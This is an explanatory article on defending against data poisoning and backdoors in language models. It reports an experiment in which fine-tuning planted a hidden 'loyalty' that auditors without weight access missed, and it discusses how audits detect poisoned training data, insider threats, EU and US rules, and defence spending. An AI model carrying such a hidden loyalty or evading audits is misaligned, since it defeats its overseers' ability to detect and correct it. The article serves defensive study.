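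Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how suspicious 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.1%, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, which would still have been enough to start an investigation. But random samples help only when poison is this common. If 60,000 poisoned documents were spread among billions of web pages, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none.

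The experiment shows that fine-tuning can hide a narrow loyalty from auditors who lack access to the weights, but not that the model plans, adapts or pursues a goal. The loyalty was also fragile. It appeared in at most 3% of the new conversations that an automated auditor held with the diluted models, even though the auditor knew everything about the loyalty. Methods that examine a model's internal activity may do better, but the team did not test them.

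No study has shown that such a loyalty can be planted through web text, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an attacker could control the result precisely enough. An insider or a supplier of weights is a more realistic threat. Insiders include executives, who may have the authority to override security controls. Comment filters would not stop them. The better defence is to require several people to approve changes to training data and weights, and keep records that no one person can alter.

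### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act mentions poisoning explicitly. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data or pretrained components. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The word "outputs" matters because a backdoor can leave a system's measured performance unchanged.

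These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies had published only one by October 2026, on quality management. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching legal requirement. With no such standard for poisoning, most still lack a simple way to show they have done enough about it.

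Writing those standards will be difficult. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the law's terms with machine-learning research and finds several challenges in putting them into practice. For poisoning, one problem is that no test can certify that a model has no backdoor. A workable standard would have to specify precautions and measurements instead, such as a persistence test with harmless canaries.

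Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which already apply. They can follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission explains that the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only this small group. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter's measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model can't rely on these checks alone, since Article 15 applies to the whole system. It should ask for evidence of the checks in its contract with the developer.

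US guidance is mostly voluntary. The standards agency NIST publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning that covers poisoned data and poisoned models. In May 2025, security agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly published advice on AI data security. They recommended tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. Neither publication addresses how much poisoned data gets through a developer's own filters. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write more concrete technical guidance for protecting models throughout development.

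### Where to spend first

Spending should begin with the cheapest route to a seriously harmful behaviour, and then move to the next cheapest as that route becomes harder.

A frontier developer should first protect its weights, its post-training data and the accounts that can change them, because a few hundred bad examples or one replaced file could do more damage than millions of comments. Several people should have to approve each change, and the company should regularly check that the model it serves matches the one it approved. It should then measure p and s with harmless canaries, so that it can avoid paying for filters it doesn't need. The third priority is stricter screening of comments and other text from strangers. After that, the developer can fund more costly searches of the data and the finished model, and share what it finds. Its own agents need sandboxes and limited permissions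 from the start, since these work against every route of attack.

An open-model developer has less money, and other people build on its work. It should first secure its publishing accounts and sign its releases, because one stolen credential could expose everyone who downloads the model. It should then pin and review the fine-tuning datasets it takes from others. Next, it should take cheap precautions with web data by checking fingerprints where they exist, separating comments from articles and keeping each document's address. A small persistence test is worth paying for, but repeated large pretraining runs probably aren't. Publishing the data and filters helps attackers somewhat, but it also lets universities and larger companies look for poison at their own expense.

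A company that buys models can do little about pretraining data and shouldn't pay to inspect it. It should spend first on limiting what its agents can do, including their access to backups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that if an agent's credentials can also change the backups, one attack may destroy both the data and the means of recovering it. The company should then pin versions, wait a short time before installing updates, and keep an inventory of everything its agents read. For important decisions, it can compare answers from models by different developers, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for governments. Scanning weights is worthwhile only if the company downloads models, and even then it should come last, because a clean scan rules out few kinds of backdoor.
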